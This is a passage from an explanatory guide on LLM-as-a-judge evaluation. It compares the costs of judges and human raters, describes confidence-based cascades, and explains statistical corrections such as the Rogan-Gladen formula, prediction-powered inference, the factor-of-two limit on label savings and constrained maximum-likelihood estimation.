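DiffusionGemma was five to seven times faster than Gemma, partly because its replies were shorter. When scoring, it produced about three times as many tokens per second, and its typical reply was 101 tokens long, compared with 252 for Gemma.

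The faster judge agreed with human raters about as well as Gemma did on 120 pairs of answers, each rated by five people. Its weighted kappa with them was 0.32, and Gemma's was 0.30. Across three diffusion judges and three conventional ones, the average difference was −0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.042 to 0.045. Casu and colleagues measured speed for only one pair of models, so other diffusion judges may have a larger or smaller speed advantage.

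### What people cost

Dev and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with people who had no specialist training in what they were grading. The last column uses a typical crowdsourcing rate of $15.98 an hour, including the platform's fee.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | One person at $60 an hour | One person at crowdsourcing rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 school essays | $0.19, 10 seconds | $300, 5 hours | $80 |
| 48 biology answers | $0.16, 16 seconds | $240, 4 hours | $64 |

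At $60 an hour, a person cost about 1,500 times as much as the judge on either task, and at crowdsourcing rates about 400 times as much. (The RAND report gives 726 times for the essays, but its own figures of $79.90 and $0.19 work out to about 420.) The judge's prices are from July 2025.

These costs are for nonexperts, whom GPT-4.1 matched or beat in accuracy, and skilled work costs more. People spent about 500 hours labeling RuVerBench's 2,458 items, which at $49 an hour comes to about $24,500, or $10 per item. A judge priced at $2 per million tokens would cost about $106 to read all the same material once, not counting output tokens.

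The comparison also leaves out the cost of the human labels that a developer needs to check the judge. Having two people rate 300 answers at the $60 rate would cost about $3,800 if each answer took as long to rate as an essay. At 0.4 cents per rating, that would pay for more than 900,000 ratings from the judge. A judge therefore saves money when the developer will use it many times, but for a one-off test of a few hundred responses, it may be simpler to have people rate them all.

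### Cascades

A cascade runs the cheapest check first and passes on only the cases that check can't settle. Suppose the shop has 1,000 answers to rate on 10 criteria:

1. A program fails 100 answers that give the wrong deadline.
2. GPT-5.6 Luna rates the other 900 and is confident about 700 of them. The input costs $3.60.
3. Claude Fable 5.2 rates the remaining 200, for $32, and is unsure about 20.
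4. A person rates those 20 for about $1.70 each, or $34 in total.

The cascade costs about $70, compared with $160 for using Fable on every answer and $1,700 for using people. In the cascade, the person handles 2% of the answers but accounts for almost half the cost.

Each stage should give only the kinds of verdict it reliably gets right. The program can fail an answer for a wrong date, but an answer with the right date may still be rude, so it has to go on to the judge. Cases settled at one stage never reach later stages, so the developers should have a person check a random sample of those too.

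The cascade also needs a rule for when a judge is confident enough. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed one for pairwise judging in *Trust or Escalate*. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo how confident it was, or read the probability it gave its verdict, the figures differed from its actual agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. They instead prompted the judge five times, each time with five example choices from a different human rater, and averaged the probabilities. Confidence is low when these five simulated raters disagree. This method cut the average error to under 10 points.

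To set the threshold, they used about 500 comparisons with human labels. They started with a very high threshold and counted how often the judge disagreed with people on the comparisons above it. They then calculated an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement, and kept lowering the threshold while this limit stayed within the target. For example, 20 disagreements in 200 comparisons is a rate of 10%, but the upper limit is about 13%, so the threshold meets a target of 85% agreement but not one of 90%.

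The result is a guarantee that

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \lambda) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

where $\lambda$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ is the rate of disagreement the developer will accept. The guarantee itself holds with a chosen probability, 90% in these experiments, because the 500 comparisons might be unrepresentative by bad luck.

The guarantee covers only the comparisons the judges decide, and only on average, so the judges could still be wrong about most questions of one kind. It also assumes that new comparisons come from the same source as the labeled ones. The method still met its targets in over 90% of runs when the responses came from models missing from the labeled set, but that result doesn't show that it would work on new kinds of questions.

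Jung and colleagues tested cascades on Chatbot Arena votes with a target of 80% agreement. The models are now old, so the results are useful mainly for showing the trade-off. Costs are relative to one GPT-4 Turbo call per comparison.

| Judges, in order | Agreement with people | Comparisons decided | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo only | 77.8% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo | 80.2% | 77.6% | 0.22 |
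| Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 68.3% | 0.13 |

These cascades used one simulated rater per judge. Using five costs much more and helps little. With a target of 85%, going from one to five raised the share of comparisons decided from 60.9% to 63.2% and the cost from 0.66 to 2.85, nearly three times the cost of calling GPT-4 Turbo once for every comparison.

The savings also exclude the cost of handling comparisons that no judge decided. Out of 1,000 comparisons, the cascade with GPT-4 Turbo leaves 224 undecided and the cheaper one leaves 317. If people rate these at $1.70 each, the cheaper cascade costs about $158 more in labor, far more than it is likely to save on judge calls. A developer who sends undecided comparisons to people should usually choose the cascade that decides the most.

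One person may not be enough for those cases. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human votes per comparison. On average, 90% of votes matched the majority on comparisons the judges had decided, but 82% did on comparisons the judges had left undecided.

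## How can a few human labels correct a judge's scores?

A developer often needs only an average, such as the share of a bot's answers that people would pass. In that case, people can label a small sample of the answers, and the developer can use those labels to estimate how far off the judge's average is.

### Why more judged responses don't help

The online shop's judge passes 95% of good answers (its sensitivity) and fails 50% of bad ones (its specificity). If 60 of every 100 answers are good, the judge passes 57 of those and wrongly passes 20 of the 40 bad ones, so its pass rate is 77%.

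The two kinds of error cancel at only one true pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge reports too high a rate when the true rate is below that point and too low a rate when it is above. For the shop's judge the point is about 91%, so the judge overstates the pass rate of almost any bot that needs improvement.

Judging more answers doesn't remove this error. With 200,000 answers, the 77% would have a margin of error of only about 0.2 points, but the true rate would still be 60%.

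High agreement with people doesn't rule out this problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality and ran ordinary significance tests on the raw scores of biased judges. On rating scales, false findings were most common when the judge's weighted kappa with people was between 0.80 and 0.90. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but one judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a false finding about 37% of the time. A judge can agree closely with people and still favor one system slightly but consistently, which can lead a test to find a significant difference where none exists.

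### Correcting for the judge's error rates

If the developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra recovers the true rate:

$$\text{true pass rate} = \frac{\text{judged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If the shop's judge passes 86% of one bot's answers and 77% of another's, the corrected rates are 0.36/0.45 = 80% and 0.27/0.45 = 60%. The correction widens the gap between the bots from 9 points to 20.

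The result depends heavily on the specificity, which the shop knows only roughly.

| | Judged rate | Corrected, if specificity is 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bot | 86% | 74% | 80% | 84% |
| Second bot | 77% | 49% | 60% | 67% |

The first bot has the higher pass rate in every column because the same error rates apply to both bots. But the shop's interval for specificity runs from about 30% to 70%. That range alone would put the second bot's pass rate anywhere between 28% and 72%.

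Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{y(1-y)}{N} + (1-x)^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_{\text{bad}}} + x^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_{\text{good}}}\right]$$

Here $y$ is the judged rate on $N$ responses, $s$ is the sensitivity, $t$ is the specificity and $J = s + t - 1$ (Youden's J). The shop estimated $s$ and $t$ from $m_{\text{good}} = 80$ good and $m_{\text{bad}} = 20$ bad answers. With 2,000 judged answers, the second bot's corrected rate is 60%, and its margin is 21 points. The margin would be more than 20 points even with unlimited judged answers.

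Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from having so few bad answers. With 50 good and 50 bad answers, the margin would be about 15 points. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a pilot of about 10 answers of each kind, then calculating how to divide the remaining labels. The shop must not look for bad answers among those the judge failed, because that would make the judge's specificity seem higher than it is.

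If people labeled 100 of the second bot's answers and ignored the judge, the margin would be just under 10 points. Collecting new labels for the correction therefore makes sense only if the judge is accurate. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to beat plain human labeling with the same number of labels. At 90%, the correction is better only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. On votes from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

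### When the judge errs differently on a new model

The correction is still attractive because the developer might be able to reuse old labels. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the developer can label one bot's answers and use those labels to correct the scores of every later bot.

But suppose the second bot sounds more confident, and the judge catches only 30% of its bad answers. The judge then passes 85% of the bot's answers instead of 77%. A correction that still assumes a specificity of 50% gives an estimate of 78%, when the bot's true rate is 60%. Dividing by $J$ turns an 8-point error in the judged rate into an 18-point error in the corrected rate.

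*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's responses but only 0.09 on Gemma's, mainly because it passed so many of Gemma's wrong responses.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
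|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The judge's raw verdicts gave a result in the wrong direction with high apparent certainty, and applying the same correction to every model made it worse. Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but made the interval too wide to be useful.

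Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ on each model's responses before sharing error rates between models. If the two values clearly differ, the developer shouldn't share the error rates. But similar values don't guarantee a correct comparison. On math questions, the difference in $J$ was small enough to be chance, and the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

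### Prediction-powered inference

If people can label some of the new model's own responses, the developer doesn't need to assume that the judge's error rates carry over. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, averages the judge's scores over a large set of responses, then adds the mean difference between human and judge scores on a small labeled set:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (H_j - J_j)$$

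In this formula, $J_i$ is the judge's score for response $i$ and $H_j$ is the human score for response $j$. The first sum covers the $N$ responses that only the judge scored, and the second covers the $n$ responses that people scored too. If the judge scores responses 17 points too high on average, the second term subtracts about 17 points, whatever the reason for the error. The scores can be passes and fails (1 and 0) or ratings on a longer scale.

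The variance also has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(J)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(H - J)}{n}$$

Judging more responses shrinks only the first part. The second part depends on the number of human labels and on how much the judge's errors vary between responses. A judge that always scored exactly one point too high would add nothing to the second part.

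Suppose the judge passes 79% of 2,000 answers from the second bot. People label another 100, chosen at random, and pass 60. The judge passes 77 of these 100: 57 that people passed and 20 that they failed. The mean difference is (60 − 77)/100 = −17 points, so the estimated human pass rate is 79 − 17 = 62%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 79% | ±1.8 |
| Human labels only | 60% | ±9.6 |
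| Error-rate correction | 64% | ±15.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 62% | ±9.0 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 61% | ±8.3 |

The tuned version, called PPI++, gives the judge's scores a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{H} + \lambda\,(\bar{J}_N - \bar{J}_n)$$

The estimate starts from the human average $\bar{H}$ and moves up if the judge scored the labeled responses lower than the rest, or down if it scored them higher. A weight sets the size of this adjustment. The best weight here is about 0.58, which gives 60 + 0.58 × (79 − 77) ≈ 61%. If the judge is useless, the best weight is close to 0 and the estimate is close to $\bar{H}$.

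Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large samples of pass-or-fail labels, the tuned version has the lowest variance of these corrected estimates and the error-rate correction has the highest. They then estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, using GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini as judges and 41 to 49 human votes per estimate. The tuned version's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, while the error-rate correction's were 76 to 96 points wide, which gives almost no information. But the usual formula gives an interval about 25 points wide from the human votes alone, so using these judges apparently did not reduce the number of human labels needed.

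On the biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, the tuned version put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. Gemma was ahead, but its true lead of 4.8 points fell below the interval (5.9 to 23.7).

### Why the labeled sample must be random

The method assumes that the judge's average error is the same, apart from chance, on the labeled responses as on the others. Suppose the shop asked people to check only the 23 answers that the judge had failed, and they passed 3. The mean difference would be +13 points and the estimate 92%, when the true rate is about 60%. The estimate would be too high because the check would find the judge's 3 unfair fails but none of its 20 unfair passes.

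Old labels cause a similar problem. On the first bot's answers, people passed 80% and the judge passed 86%, a difference of −6 points. If the shop applied this difference to a second bot with a judged rate of 77%, it would get 71% instead of 60%. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction because it still works when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler's results show that relying on this condition is risky, so new labels are safer for important decisions.

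A random sample can give some responses a higher chance of selection than others. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends labeling more of the kinds of responses on which the judge predicts human ratings poorly. Each label then needs a weight of one divided by its response's chance of selection. In Kim's examples, this reduced the number of labels needed by at most 13%. Most methods also require a sampling plan that doesn't depend on the labels collected so far, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent extensions that relax this requirement.

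The labeled responses must also be separate from those used to tune the judge, or the correction will be too small. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each system under comparison. If the systems answer the same questions, people should label every system's answer to each question chosen for labeling.

### How many labels can a judge save?

The saving depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. With tuned prediction-powered inference, $n$ human labels are worth about

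$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}}$$

labels without a judge. In the shop's example $\rho^2$ is 0.27, so 100 labels do the work of about 135. Unlimited judging would raise this only to 138.

Kim asks how many labels a developer needs, when using a judge, to match the precision of 200 human labels alone. With a $\rho^2$ of 0.7 and 2,000 judged responses, the developer needs 65, and judging more responses can never reduce that below 60. For the shop's judge, the minimum would be about 145. In Arawjo's simulations, the saving became worthwhile at a $\rho^2$ of about 0.4, where each label counted for roughly one and a half labels. Below 0.2, the judge wasn't worth using.

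### The factor-of-two limit

Developers most want to save human labels when they evaluate a new model that may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many responses the judge scores.

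The proof makes these assumptions:

- The human label and the judge's verdict are both pass or fail, and the human label counts as the truth.
- People label a uniformly random sample.
- The method uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the questions.
- The judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gives a good response.

Three unknown numbers describe the data: the model's pass rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The Cramér–Rao bound gives the lowest variance that an unbiased estimate of the pass rate can have. Dorner and colleagues calculated this bound and found that tuned prediction-powered inference reaches it, so no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by more than $1/(1 - \rho^2)$.

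The second step is to show that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half. Suppose a model gives 90 good and 10 bad responses out of 100, and the judge also makes 10 mistakes. The most useful judge with that many mistakes catches all 10 bad responses and wrongly fails 10 good ones. Every response it passes is good, but half of the 20 it fails are good too. In this case $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and each human label counts for 1.8 labels. Dorner and colleagues checked every other combination that the assumptions allow and found none better. For a model with pass rate $b$, each human label in this best case counts for $2b$ labels, which approaches 2 only as the model becomes perfect.

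The limit is higher if the judge is better than the model it rates. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 4. The actual gain can be smaller. The shop's judge agrees with people on 77% of the second bot's answers, which is higher than the bot's 60% pass rate, but it multiplies the effective number of labels by less than 1.4.

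Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible savings on real data. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, the savings factor was below 2, often far below, except when the stronger judges rated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it stayed below 2 for all six models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor, but not above 2 when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge. These models are old, but the theorem concerns how the judge compares with the model it rates, so it applies equally to a current judge rating a still newer model.

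The most promising way around the limit is to choose tasks that are easier to judge than to do. A judge with the returns policy and the delivery date in its prompt may easily detect a wrong deadline, even if the bot often gives one.

### Using only bounds on the error rates

The limit also assumes that the developer knows nothing about the judge's error rates beyond what the new labels show, but developers often have a rough idea from earlier tests. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (April 2026) introduced a method that uses this knowledge in *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. The developer supplies a small labeled set, a large judged set, and a plausible range for each error rate instead of an exact value.

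The method then looks for the pass rate $x$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $t$ that make the observed data most probable, considering only values inside the ranges. The probability of the data is proportional to

$$(xs)^{a}\,[x(1-s)]^{b}\,[(1-x)(1-t)]^{c}\,[(1-x)t]^{d}\;y^{u}(1-y)^{v}$$

with $y = xs + (1-x)(1-t)$. Among the labeled responses, $a$ counts those that both people and the judge passed, $b$ those that only people passed, $c$ those that only the judge passed, and $d$ those that both failed. Among the rest, the judge passed $u$ and failed $v$.

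Suppose the shop is confident that the judge's sensitivity is between 90% and 98% and its specificity is between 40% and 60%. If the judge passes 77% of a large set of answers, the true pass rate must be between about 45% and 74%. If people then label 20 answers and pass 16, the estimate from the labels alone would be 80%, but the method's estimate would be no higher than about 74%.

In simulations, this method gave smaller errors than tuned prediction-powered inference when the ranges contained the true error rates. The advantage was largest with few human labels or a poor judge. With 50 human labels and 10,000 judged responses, narrow ranges around the wrong values could make the method as bad as prediction-powered inference or worse, and somewhat wider ranges were safer.

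Shen and colleagues also tried the method on real data, using ranges estimated from the human labels. When Llama 3.3 70B judged whether Alpaca 7B's responses were unsafe, the mean squared error was around 9% lower than with the best existing methods, about the same improvement as adding 10% more human labels. Grouping the responses by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately cut the error by over 30% when labels were scarce.

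A wrong range causes a bias that more data won't remove, so prediction-powered inference does better once there are enough human labels. When most responses are good, a wrong range for the sensitivity does the most harm, because the judge has many more chances to fail a good response than to pass a bad one.
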